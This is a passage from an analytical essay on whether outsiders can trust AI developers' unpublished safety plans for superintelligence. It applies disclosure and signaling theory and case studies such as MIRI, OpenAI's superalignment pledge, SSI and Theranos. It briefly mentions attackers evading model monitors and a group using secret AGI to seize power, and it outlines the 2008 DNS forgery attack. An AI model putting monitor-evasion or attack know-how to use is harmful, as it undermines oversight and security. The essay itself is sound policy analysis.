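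A developer might also withhold its plan to avoid helping attackers, since somebody trying to steal a model or evade its monitors would like to know how the defenses work. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. Every developer has security details like these, whether or not it has thought about superintelligence. An end-to-end plan might include them in an appendix, but a developer could usually publish the plan's assumptions and decision points without them.

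Publishing a plan is legally riskier for some developers than for others. Prosecutors can compare a published promise to stop with what the company later does, so a company that expects to break the promise has the most to fear. An honest company also has some reason to worry, because a frank estimate of danger could look bad in court. Lawyers might also advise a company with no plan against publishing, since a thin plan would embarrass it and an invented one could be illegal in California. The legal risk comes mostly from promises and admissions rather than technical assumptions. Keeping a plan secret doesn't fully protect a company either, as California's complaint against OpenAI already alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

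A company might withhold its entire safety plan because it fears a political reaction, and that fear grows as the contents become more alarming. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will hide their progress because they fear a public backlash and harder racing by competitors, and adds that they might also privately fear being shut down. He cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. He is writing about secret capabilities, but a company might hide a safety plan for the same reasons if, say, the plan accepted a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A company with no plan would have at least as much to fear from saying so. For outsiders, this fear is a poor excuse for secrecy, because the secrecy keeps the public from learning what it would object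 to.

The last common reason for not publishing is that the plan is still changing. A developer with no plan can give this reason almost honestly, since it becomes true once someone starts writing. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai credit for the existential-risk strategy it said it was developing. Seven months later, the institute was still urging Z.ai to publish a full safety framework and criticizing it for deferring entirely to government guidance. A changing plan also justifies only a delay in publishing. Several companies already publish safety frameworks and revise them, so a developer could publish a dated draft, or at least say when to expect one.

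Most of these reasons justify withholding only parts of a plan, so outsiders can apply the 2c rule to each part separately. Suppose c, the loss from publishing, is 0.2 for the training methods but only 0.02 for the stopping conditions. A developer would then withhold methods of quality below 0.4 and stopping conditions of quality below 0.04. If it withholds its methods, they may still be fairly good, but withholding its stopping conditions suggests that it has hardly any, particularly as it could publish them and redact everything else.

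### Would openness mostly help rivals?

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought openness about AGI would be bad because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not. He points out that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while it was still being kept secret from Congress.

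Kokotajlo's main argument for openness is that it would let more people look for mistakes. Under secrecy, he expects only a few dozen people to work out whether the most advanced systems are trustworthy, and an equally small group of leaders to decide which warnings to take seriously. Those leaders would be biased toward thinking that they had not taken huge risks. If outside scientists could study the models and criticize the company's safety case, a written argument for why it isn't endangering the public, he estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into the problem. The same leaders would still make the decisions, but they would hear from more people first. He also worries that a group with secret control of AGI could use it to seize power.

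His proposals include a public safety case that the company keeps up to date, freedom for employees to criticize it without prior approval, and monitored access to internal models for at least 10,000 outside researchers. He does not want companies to release everything. For example, terrorists should not get the model weights. He says he is not confident in the overall argument, and less confident in any particular set of policies.

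One commenter objected that Kokotajlo had considered foreign spies but not domestic competitors. American companies probably spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn more from openness. Rivals could use test results, model access and employees' remarks to see which research directions work, attract investment, and train their own models on the leader's outputs. The commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how much openness would speed up rivals.

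A respondent conceded that these were good reasons for a company not to open up alone, but argued that a rule covering every company should be judged by its overall effect. That would depend mainly on whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind. The respondent also suggested that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, while the public lacks credible information and can dismiss what it hears as hype. The objector had some sympathy with this, but worried that openness might penalize careful companies if those that guard their secrets best also spend the most on safety.

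The objection applies more to sharing models and test results than to publishing a safety plan. Kokotajlo argues that safety-case arguments do little to help a competitor race faster, and this seems right for most of an end-to-end plan, except detailed training methods. Silence is also harder for outsiders to interpret while publication is voluntary, because a developer with a good plan may stay silent to avoid helping rivals that publish nothing in return. If every major developer had to publish, that explanation would be much weaker.

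### People are too generous to silence

Unraveling requires outsiders to be suspicious of silence, and experiments suggest that many aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses.

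Film releases provide a test outside the laboratory. Studios usually show films to critics before release, but sometimes refuse, a practice called cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, examined all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theaters between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics. The withheld films were mostly bad, averaging 30 out of 100 on the review site Metacritic once critics saw them, and none scored above 67.

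If audiences had understood this, cold-opened films would have earned about as much as equally bad films that critics had reviewed. They earned more, after adjustments for quality, budget, advertising, number of theaters and other factors. An earlier paper from the same project, *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), put the difference at 10% to 30% of domestic box-office revenue. Viewers also seem to have been disappointed, rating cold-opened films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than reviewed films of comparable quality. The revenue advantage was smaller in Mexico, where films typically opened later, after American reviews were available.

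Brown and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people stop at different points in the unraveling argument. Somebody who doesn't think about the studio's motives assumes that an unreviewed film is average, or 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Somebody who thinks one step further realizes that studios will withhold films below 50, and estimates 25. Only somebody who follows the argument to the end estimates 0.

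The studies can't show that withholding films from critics caused the extra revenue, because studios choose which films to withhold and may know something about them that the data don't capture, such as an unusually good trailer. Brown and colleagues found some evidence against the trailer explanation, since heavy marketing went with lower revenue for cold-opened films. But the revenue advantage was statistically significant in 2006–2009 but not in 2000–2005.

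Studios may have learned faster than audiences. They withheld about 6% of films from critics in the earlier period and 18% in the later one, perhaps because they had noticed that bad films did well without reviews. AI developers could likewise learn to withhold bad plans if investors and legislators treat an unpublished plan as an average one. A plan for superintelligence would also take far longer to test than a film, which moviegoers can judge within two hours.

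### Four companies that did not answer a survey

On April 20, the Future of Life Institute emailed nine companies a 35-question survey for its 2026 index, meant to fill gaps in what they had published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. For the previous edition, five of eight companies had answered, according to Fortune (2025).

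The four companies that didn't answer the survey also received the four lowest overall scores, which is consistent with unraveling. But part of this pattern is built in, because the index gives credit for answering the survey and the answers can earn credit elsewhere. The gap between Z.ai, the lowest-scoring company that answered, and Alibaba Cloud, the highest-scoring one that didn't, was only 0.01 on a scale that runs to 4.3.

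Companies may also have innocent reasons for ignoring the survey. The institute publishes the answers in full, which is a drawback for any company that dislikes disclosure, and it campaigns for policies that some companies oppose. Mistral told Axios that the index's approach penalizes open-source efforts like its own, although it did not give this as a reason for ignoring the survey. The institute cautions that Chinese companies work under a regulatory system that relies less on voluntary public documentation than the systems in the United States and Europe. A company may also have decided that answering 35 questions from a nonprofit was not worth the time.

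These explanations fit xAI less well. It had answered the survey for every earlier edition, so a long-standing objection to the institute can't explain why it didn't respond in 2026. Something had changed, but it could have been anything from the company's attitude to safety to the departure of the employee who used to answer the survey.

The survey was also only an indirect test of whether a company had a plan for superintelligence. Sixteen of its questions were about whistleblowing policies, and others covered external testing and the internal use of models. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with an end-to-end plan would ignore such a survey 30% of the time, and a company without one 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.6, so an outsider who began with a 20% probability that the company had a plan should lower it to about 13%.

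## What became of earlier claims about undisclosed plans and methods

Developers make claims year after year, so outsiders can also ask how earlier ones turned out. A good record makes a new claim more believable, but only if somebody could check the old claims and the speaker still has something to lose. There are a few relevant cases in AI, and some with clearer outcomes in politics, business and computer security.

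### How a reputation gives words value

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modeled a listener who has to decide whether to trust a speaker with uncertain motives. The speaker may be a friend who shares the listener's interests or an enemy who doesn't, and can show reliability only through conduct. An enemy therefore has a reason to give accurate information at first, and then to lie once a single lie would gain more than continued trust.

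Suppose, for illustration, that a reputation for honesty is worth 10 a year to a developer, and that the developer values each year at 90% of the one before. If a lie came out at once, the developer would lose 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90, so it would gain overall only from a lie worth more than 90. But if the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected loss is just 9, and far more lies would benefit it. Delay also reduces the loss, to about 31 if the lie comes out after ten years, because the developer keeps its reputation until then.

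Reputation also deters lying less when it will soon stop mattering. If superintelligence arrives in three years and nobody cares about old promises afterward, the developer loses only about 24 even when its lie is exposed immediately. If only the arrival of superintelligence can expose the lie, the expected loss is zero.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies a similar problem, in which an established shop faces possible competitors in one town after another. If everyone knows that price wars lose the shop money, it won't fight in the last town. Competitors can then work out that it won't fight in the second-to-last town either, and so on back to the first. But if competitors think there is even a small chance that the shop enjoys fighting, an ordinary shop will fight early on to keep them unsure. It stops toward the end, when few towns are left to protect.

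A developer's good record on small matters, such as release dates and test results, is weak evidence that it is honest about larger ones. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that a dishonest one would still tell the truth about small matters 90% of the time. Five accurate statements in a row would raise the probability of honesty only from 50% to 63%. A dishonest developer would save its lie for something important, like whether it has a plan for superintelligence. Developers' records on larger matters are less reassuring, since several have weakened public pledges to pause.

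### MIRI's private research

MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its research private, four years before its leaders challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans. Under the policy in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. He wanted one whose results people could understand and align. He described the general themes but withheld the technical details.

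Soares called the work "blue sky" research and did not claim to have a finished plan. But he wrote that none of the staff expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it would eventually lead to ways to attack every basic alignment problem.

Soares's main reason for secrecy was that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought MIRI's results could turn out like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and could be published without speeding up anybody's computer, or like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. He thought it would be hard to tell which in advance. Researchers had also reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they didn't have to worry ahead of time about the consequences of sharing their ideas.

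Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and show donors that the work deserved support. Within weeks, a reviewer who compared AI safety groups for donors wrote that funding anyone who claims to do important secret work invites charlatans, but refusing to fund such work gives researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas. The reviewer also listed less flattering explanations for the silence, including that the researchers had produced nothing publishable. A possible solution was for major donors to read the private work and vouch for it, but the reviewer knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

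Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $7,703,750 to MIRI in 2020, an amount set by combining the judgments of a committee. Its published explanation does not mention anyone reading MIRI's private research. The grant shows that informed people had confidence in MIRI, but they could have based that confidence on its staff and earlier public work.

Twenty-five months after the announcement, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Some colleagues still hoped to rescue the work, and others were leaving.

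Nothing suggests that MIRI was lying in 2018. It openly described the drawbacks of its policy, and it later reported its own failure. But people who fully trusted its sincerity could still have been too optimistic about its research, because the researchers themselves were. Outside critics might have spotted a flaw sooner, although those who disliked the whole approach might have contributed little. Without the technical details, outsiders also couldn't judge which of Soares's three explanations was right.

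In a LessWrong discussion of MIRI's secrecy, one participant suggested separating two kinds of trust. Donors might reasonably pay a researcher with a good public record to work in secret, much as a university gives a professor tenure. But that doesn't mean anyone should take the researcher's advice when it rests on the secret work. A developer that asks legislators to hold off because it has a private safety plan is asking for the second kind of trust.

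### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, its name for the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping its public promise. OpenAI did not publish its total computing power or how much each project received, both commercially sensitive figures, and no outside auditor vouched for the allocation. The best reassurance was that two respected safety researchers had put their names to the project.

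OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023. If its computing power later grew tenfold, OpenAI could keep the promise by giving the team only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say how much of the allocation the team would get in each of the four years.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, based on about half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised 20% of computing power.

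Outsiders cannot calculate the actual share without OpenAI's figures, and former employees may have had grievances. But Leike complained under his own name and had led the team, so he was well placed to know. Other insiders had a strong reason to keep quiet. Vox reported the same month that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested equity if they criticized the company. OpenAI later said it would not enforce those terms.

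The 20% figure made the pledge sound easier to check than it was. If OpenAI had published its total computing power and reported the team's share every quarter, outsiders could have noticed a shortfall before the team's leaders resigned.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc. and Nvidia's private look

A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In the announcement covered by Hetzner (2024), they described SSI as their mission, their name and their entire product roadmap. They also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. This comes close to claiming to have an undisclosed plan, because promising to keep safety ahead implies knowing a way to do so.

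SSI's founders said little about how they would make superintelligence safe. According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said that by "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety, rather than the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety. The comparison indicates how serious a failure he has in mind, but doesn't explain how SSI would prevent it.

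In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail" an idea he had opinions about. The idea was a machine learning principle that might explain why people learn so much better than AI systems do, though out of context the remark could easily pass for a claim about a secret safety plan. The principle might help with alignment, but it would also be valuable to anyone trying to build a more capable model, so SSI has an ordinary commercial reason to keep quiet about it. In the same interview, he described a goal for alignment, an AI that cares about sentient life, but gave no method for reaching it.

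Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, invested in SSI in July 2026, after several prominent venture capital firms had already done so. In the companies' joint announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said it had entered the partnership "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". The claim that Nvidia saw the research before investing therefore comes from the companies themselves. Neither company disclosed the size of the investment, but Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*.

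Nvidia's investment is better evidence than SSI's word alone, because somebody outside the company saw at least part of the research before putting money into it. SSI also made a more definite claim about its progress than before. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quotes the company as saying that its research had become "worth scaling" and that the investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

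An investor asks whether the research could make money, which is a different question from whether SSI could control a superintelligence. The announcement mentions no safety plan. It describes SSI's research as a new direction toward "powerful and robustly aligned" AI, but it gives no test of alignment and doesn't identify who read the research or report what they concluded about its safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs and looked forward to new ones.

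Nvidia also had other reasons to invest. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips and will now get Nvidia's newest systems. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* points out that the deal helps Nvidia fend off Google as a rival supplier. If SSI spends part of the money on Nvidia hardware, the investment is less risky than its size suggests.

A rough calculation shows how much the news should change an outsider's mind. Suppose Nvidia would make such a deal 60% of the time if SSI's research was technically promising and 30% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that the research was promising should now think 67%. Nvidia might make the deal 50% of the time if SSI had an end-to-end plan and 45% of the time if it didn't, because Nvidia could want the deal either way. That ratio is about 1.1, which raises a 20%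 probability that SSI has such a plan to only about 22%.

SSI has since given outsiders little to check. As of November 14, 2026, 29 months after SSI's founding, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) found that SSI had released no model, product, paper or public research demonstration, and had posted nothing new on its updates page since the Nvidia announcement. There is also no sign that SSI has published a safety plan.

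In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might unveil a model. Eliabayev, an expert quoted in the article, thought such a model might keep learning from its users. He saw no proof that it would be more secure, and warned that constant learning could change its nature in unexpected ways. No model appeared, and FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) put the chance of SSI showing anything in 2026 at 8%.

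SSI's founders said from the start that they would release no products on the way to superintelligence, so the company's long silence doesn't break a promise. But if SSI keeps to that strategy, outsiders may not learn whether its safety stayed ahead of its capabilities until it has a superintelligence.

### The secret plan Nixon never announced

Voters had to judge a similar claim in March 1968, when Richard Nixon, then running for president, promised that new leadership would end the war in Vietnam and win the peace. He gave few details. Many Americans came to believe he had said he had a "secret plan", but Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later traced the phrase to a reporter who needed an opening line for a story about the hazy promise.

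Nixon defended his vagueness by arguing that a candidate who might soon negotiate with North Vietnam should not reveal his bargaining position in advance. The argument had some force, since a negotiator who opens with his final offer will probably end up with that or something worse. But a candidate with no idea how to end the war could have made the same argument.

No independent person read a plan by Nixon to end the Vietnam War and vouched for it. Nixon told reporters that he had no magic formula, and that if he had one he would give it to President Lyndon Johnson. People still attribute the phrase "secret plan" to him despite this denial.

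Nixon took office in January 1969 and signed a peace agreement four years later, nearly five years after his promise. More than 20,000 Americans died in the war during his presidency, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975. He gradually withdrew American troops while strengthening South Vietnam's army, and his defenders can say that this was a plan. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, later recalled that Nixon had also hoped to frighten North Vietnam into a settlement by seeming capable of anything, including a nuclear attack.

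He may well have had ideas in 1968. Nobody can say whether events proved his plan right or wrong, because he never specified what it was, how long it would take or what would count as winning the peace. A developer that lets people believe it has a private plan for superintelligence would be protected in the same way. If its approach changed completely, it could say the new approach had been the plan all along.

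### Theranos and stealth research

Theranos made claims that were much easier to test. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003, and by 2013 it was offering blood tests to the public in Walgreens drugstores. It said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, instead of the tubes that laboratories usually draw from a vein. It kept the method a trade secret, supposedly to protect it from the large laboratory companies.

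Prominent people vouched for Theranos. Its board included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and investors valued the company at about $9 billion. But most of the directors had no expertise in laboratory medicine. Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant. *Bad Blood* (2018), by the journalist John Carreyrou, describes how Theranos refused to let the consultant see its lab. Walgreens went ahead with the deal anyway, partly because it feared losing it to a competitor.

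John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable medical research, criticized Theranos in *Stealth Research*, a February 2015 article in the medical journal JAMA. He pointed out that the company had received extensive press coverage but had published essentially nothing about its technology in peer-reviewed journals. He objected that other scientists had no way to judge whether its claims were true, but he didn't accuse it of fraud.

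That July, the Food and Drug Administration cleared one Theranos test, for a herpes virus. The clearance was independent evidence, but only for one of more than 200 tests. An outsider who took it as proof that the whole system worked would have been misled. Similarly, an outside expert who confirms that one part of a safety plan is sound has not shown that the rest is.

In October 2015, eight months after Ioannidis's article, Carreyrou reported in the Wall Street Journal that Theranos was using its own device for only a small fraction of its tests and running the others on conventional machines. Former employees were his main sources. Theranos later voided two years of results from its device and closed in 2018. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

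Anyone could have tested Theranos's main claim by sending blood from the same patient to the company and to an ordinary laboratory. Theranos still sold tests to the public for about two years before the public learned that the claim was false. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, since a private safety plan needn't involve fraud. But Theranos does show that a famous person's backing adds little credibility when that person hasn't seen the evidence or lacks the expertise to judge it.

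### A secret that proved true

In July 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky announced that he had found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. He asked people to install a fix immediately but planned not to explain the flaw until Black Hat, a security conference about a month later. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public before then. Explaining the flaw sooner would have shown criminals how to redirect web traffic and email before companies had time to protect themselves.

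Some experts already knew that attackers could try to forge DNS answers, and they suspected Kaminsky of hyping an old problem. When a DNS server asks for an address, it attaches a number between 0 and 65,535, and accepts an answer only if the number matches. An attacker who got in 100 forged answers before the real one arrived would succeed about once in 655 tries, and would need about 450 tries for an even chance. After each failure, the server would save the real answer, perhaps for a day, and the attacker would have to wait for it to expire. At one try a day, 450 tries would take more than a year.

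Kaminsky had found a way around the wait. The attacker could ask for a different nonexistent name each time, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. The server would have no saved answer for any of them, so the attacker could make hundreds of tries almost at once. A successful forged reply would also redirect the server's future questions about all of example.com. The fix made servers send each question from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel, so the attacker had to guess the port as well. This raised the number of combinations from about 65,000 to as many as 4 billion.

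The skeptics had some evidence that the flaw was real before they knew any of this. Microsoft, Cisco and other suppliers had worked with Kaminsky in secret for months and released their fixes on the same day, which they would probably not have done for an imaginary flaw. Kaminsky then explained the attack privately to two of the doubters, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi. Both changed their minds and said publicly that the danger was real. They were credible because they understood the subject, had just doubted the claim themselves, and would have looked foolish if the flaw had turned out to be trivial.

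The secret lasted 13 days, until another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a largely correct guess. Ptacek's company, Matasano, then posted a full explanation it had prepared in advance. It soon took the post down, but copies had already spread. Working attack code was available within days. Kaminsky gave his talk in August as planned, and by then the published details had shown that he was telling the truth.

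The leak is a warning to developers who might brief outsiders about a sensitive plan, and choosing and protecting such readers is a separate problem. But Kaminsky's briefing had persuaded people without making the flaw public, and he had promised to reveal it on a set date, so nobody had to trust him for long. Companies also risked little by believing him, because they only had to install an update that would do little harm if he was wrong. Legislators could do much more damage if they believed a false claim about a plan for superintelligence and delayed regulation because of it.

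The experts Kaminsky briefed could also test his attack on a computer. A reader of a plan for superintelligence could check that the plan exists, covers the right subject and contains conditions for stopping, but couldn't test it on a superintelligence. Even an excellent briefing would leave the reader less certain about the plan than Ptacek and Dai Zovi were about the attack.

### Why these cases give no success rate

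The share of these six claims that held up would be a poor starting probability for the next one. Six is a small sample, and SSI's claim is still unresolved. Nixon never made the claim that people remember, and OpenAI promised resources rather than claiming to have a secret method. None of the six was an end-to-end plan for superintelligence.

These cases are also famous partly because of how they ended. People write books and make documentaries about a founder who goes to prison for fraud, but a company that keeps an ordinary plan private and carries it out gets little attention. The flaw Kaminsky found is well known because it was real. Security researchers who hinted at a devastating flaw and then went quiet are much harder to find.

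Suppose 100 organizations each have a private plan, and half of the plans are good. If 60% of the bad plans become public but only 10% of the good ones do, the public learns of 30 bad plans and 5 good ones. Someone who counted only the known cases would conclude that 86% of private plans are bad, when the true figure is 50%. If organizations instead hid their failures and published their successes, the same method could make private plans look better than they are.

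Nobody knows whether abandoned AI safety plans or successful ones are more likely to stay hidden. Developers can abandon a private plan without telling anyone it existed, and a plan that works might remain a trade secret for years. Plans that never became public could outnumber the known ones many times over.

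## Signals that cost more to send without a plan

A developer with a real plan can try to prove it by doing something that a developer without one would find too expensive to copy. Economists call this a costly signal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account, which is about job seekers.

### Why the bluffer has to pay more

In Spence's example, some workers produce 2 units of value for an employer and others produce 1, but the employer can't tell them apart when hiring. Reaching education level y takes effort worth y for the less productive workers and y/2 for the more productive ones. The employer pays 2 to workers who reach a certain level and 1 to everybody else.

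Reaching the level therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. If the level is 1.5, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't pursue it. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 and comes out 0.25 ahead. Any level between 1 and 2 separates the two groups, even if the education teaches nothing useful for the job.

For developers with and without a safety plan, the condition is:

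honest developer's cost ≤ benefit of being believed < bluffer's cost

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a developer whether or not it has a plan, and some action costs 4 with a plan and 15 without one. An honest developer gains 6 by acting, while a bluffer would lose 5. Only the honest developer acts, so outsiders who see the action can be sure there is a plan. But if the bluffer's cost falls to 8, bluffing brings a gain of 2 and the signal stops working. A long, impressive document could easily stop working as a signal in this way, because a company without a plan can now ask an AI system to write the document.

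An action that costs both developers the same can't show outsiders which one has a plan, however expensive it is. Both would take it at a cost of 9, and neither would at 11. Outsiders also gain nothing by demanding a more expensive action than they need to tell the developers apart. In Spence's example, raising the required level of education from 1.1 to 1.9 makes the more productive workers worse off and gives the employer no new information.

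A developer with an end-to-end plan should find it easier to publish a dated list of the research results that must come before each new stage of development, because it has already worked out what it needs. A developer without a plan would have to invent the list and would then probably miss its targets in public.

### Expensive signals of something else

Spence noted that a qualification can be informative for some jobs and not for others, because it may cost less to obtain for people with one ability but not for people with another. Spending by AI developers has this problem. Suppose that a billion-dollar safety program costs a rich developer 3 and a poor one 12, whether or not they have a plan, and that being believed is again worth 10. Rich developers then pay for the program and poor ones don't, with or without a plan, so outsiders learn only which developers are rich.

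The program might still produce useful research, but a company without a plan might fund it in the hope of finding one. An investor's money is also ambiguous evidence of a plan, as Nvidia's investment in SSI showed.

Even giving up revenue can be hard to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic had concluded that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible. The company gave selected technology partners access so that they could improve their defenses before others developed similar models.

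Withholding the model may have cost Anthropic less than it appears. The analyst Pouladian (2026), in *Anthropic Just Built a Frontier Model They Cannot Afford to Run*, argued that the constraint was mainly hardware. If he was right, Anthropic couldn't have served the model to many customers anyway. Anthropic may have had both reasons, and outsiders can't separate them by looking at the decision alone. Even if caution was a reason, it concerned the dangers of one model, so the decision is weak evidence of a plan for superintelligence.

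### Four ways to pay for a signal

Political scientists have studied costly signals because governments often have a reason to bluff about going to war. Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A government sinks costs when it pays in advance, for example by mobilizing troops. It ties its hands when it does something that will hurt it later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for abandoning.

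In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war, since a leader who has made backing down too damaging may have to fight. A developer that ties its hands runs a comparable risk, because it might have to stop work while a less careful rival takes the lead.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) pointed out that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Varying these separately gives two more mechanisms. Installment costs fall on the sender in the future whatever it does. Reducible costs fall on the sender at the outset, but it can recover some or all of them by keeping its word.

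*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this scheme to AI. The table below adapts its examples to a single developer. The ratings come from Quek's experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read that an imaginary country had threatened war over some territory. The threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10, and people rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out.

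| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example for an AI developer | Average rating at costs of 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a large facility for testing models | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Promising in public to test every model before release | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Funding continuous checks on how it uses its chips | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
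| Reducible | Now, with some or all of it back if it keeps its word | Investing early in models that people can interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when the country could recover it by following through. With the other three kinds of cost, paying 2 worked no better than paying 0, and with installment costs even 10 was not reliably better. This may be because people take a small signal as a sign that the sender was unwilling to send a bigger one. A developer that staked $1 million on a claim worth billions to it might likewise look unsure of itself.

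These ratings show what people found convincing, which may not be what should have convinced them, and nobody in the experiment was judging a company. But outsiders have a good theoretical reason to look for reducible costs. Suppose a developer pays 15 for tools that let people inspect a model's reasoning. If its plan depends on those tools, it gets 11 back by using them, so its net cost is 4. A bluffer with no use for the tools loses the full 15. These are the costs in the earlier example, and the signal works. If the tools also help with ordinary product work, though, the bluffer might recover 7, so its net cost would be 8 and bluffing would be worthwhile.

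### Caution is expensive for sincere developers too

The CSET report included a case study of how companies release large language models. OpenAI published a system card alongside GPT-4, while Anthropic delayed its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. According to the report, the delay was an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue it might have earned, and it made the company's commitment to safety more credible. The report rated the system card as a weaker signal. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

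CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. It also describes a tension between transparency and security, which any developer with a sensitive plan would face.

A critical post discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's restraint didn't last. According to the post, the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, but it later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as being at the frontier. Anthropic may well have been sincere when it delayed Claude, but if the critic is right, the delay was a poor guide to what the company would do a year or two later.

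*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives several reasons why this kind of signal is difficult. It compares states that want to look ready to fight with states that want to look peaceful. A state that is ready to fight can often prove it without losing anything, by making a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon. It avoids the humiliation because it meant the threat.

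States have fewer ways to show that they are peaceful without putting themselves at risk. If a peaceful state cuts its army or accepts a one-sided arms treaty, it becomes more vulnerable to everyone else, just as an aggressive state would. Similarly, a sincere AI developer that delays a model loses customers to its rivals, just as an insincere one would. It may therefore refuse to send such a signal even though it has a plan, so a refusal is only weak evidence that a developer has no plan.

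Yoder also argues that a rising power has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it intends to do once it is strong. American observers in the early 2000s therefore struggled to learn China's long-term aims from its cooperative behavior. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the argument to a United States that might gain overwhelming power from AI, and adds two complications. The people in charge and their aims can change, so a signal sent now may not reflect the aims of the government that later holds that power. And if AI makes the economy grow enormously, a financial penalty that is serious today could be trivial later.

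Both complications apply to companies. A developer that depends on investors, customers and regulators today might need none of them if it controlled a superintelligence, so its current good behavior is better evidence of how it will act over the next few years than of how it will act at the end of its plan.

### Putting something at stake

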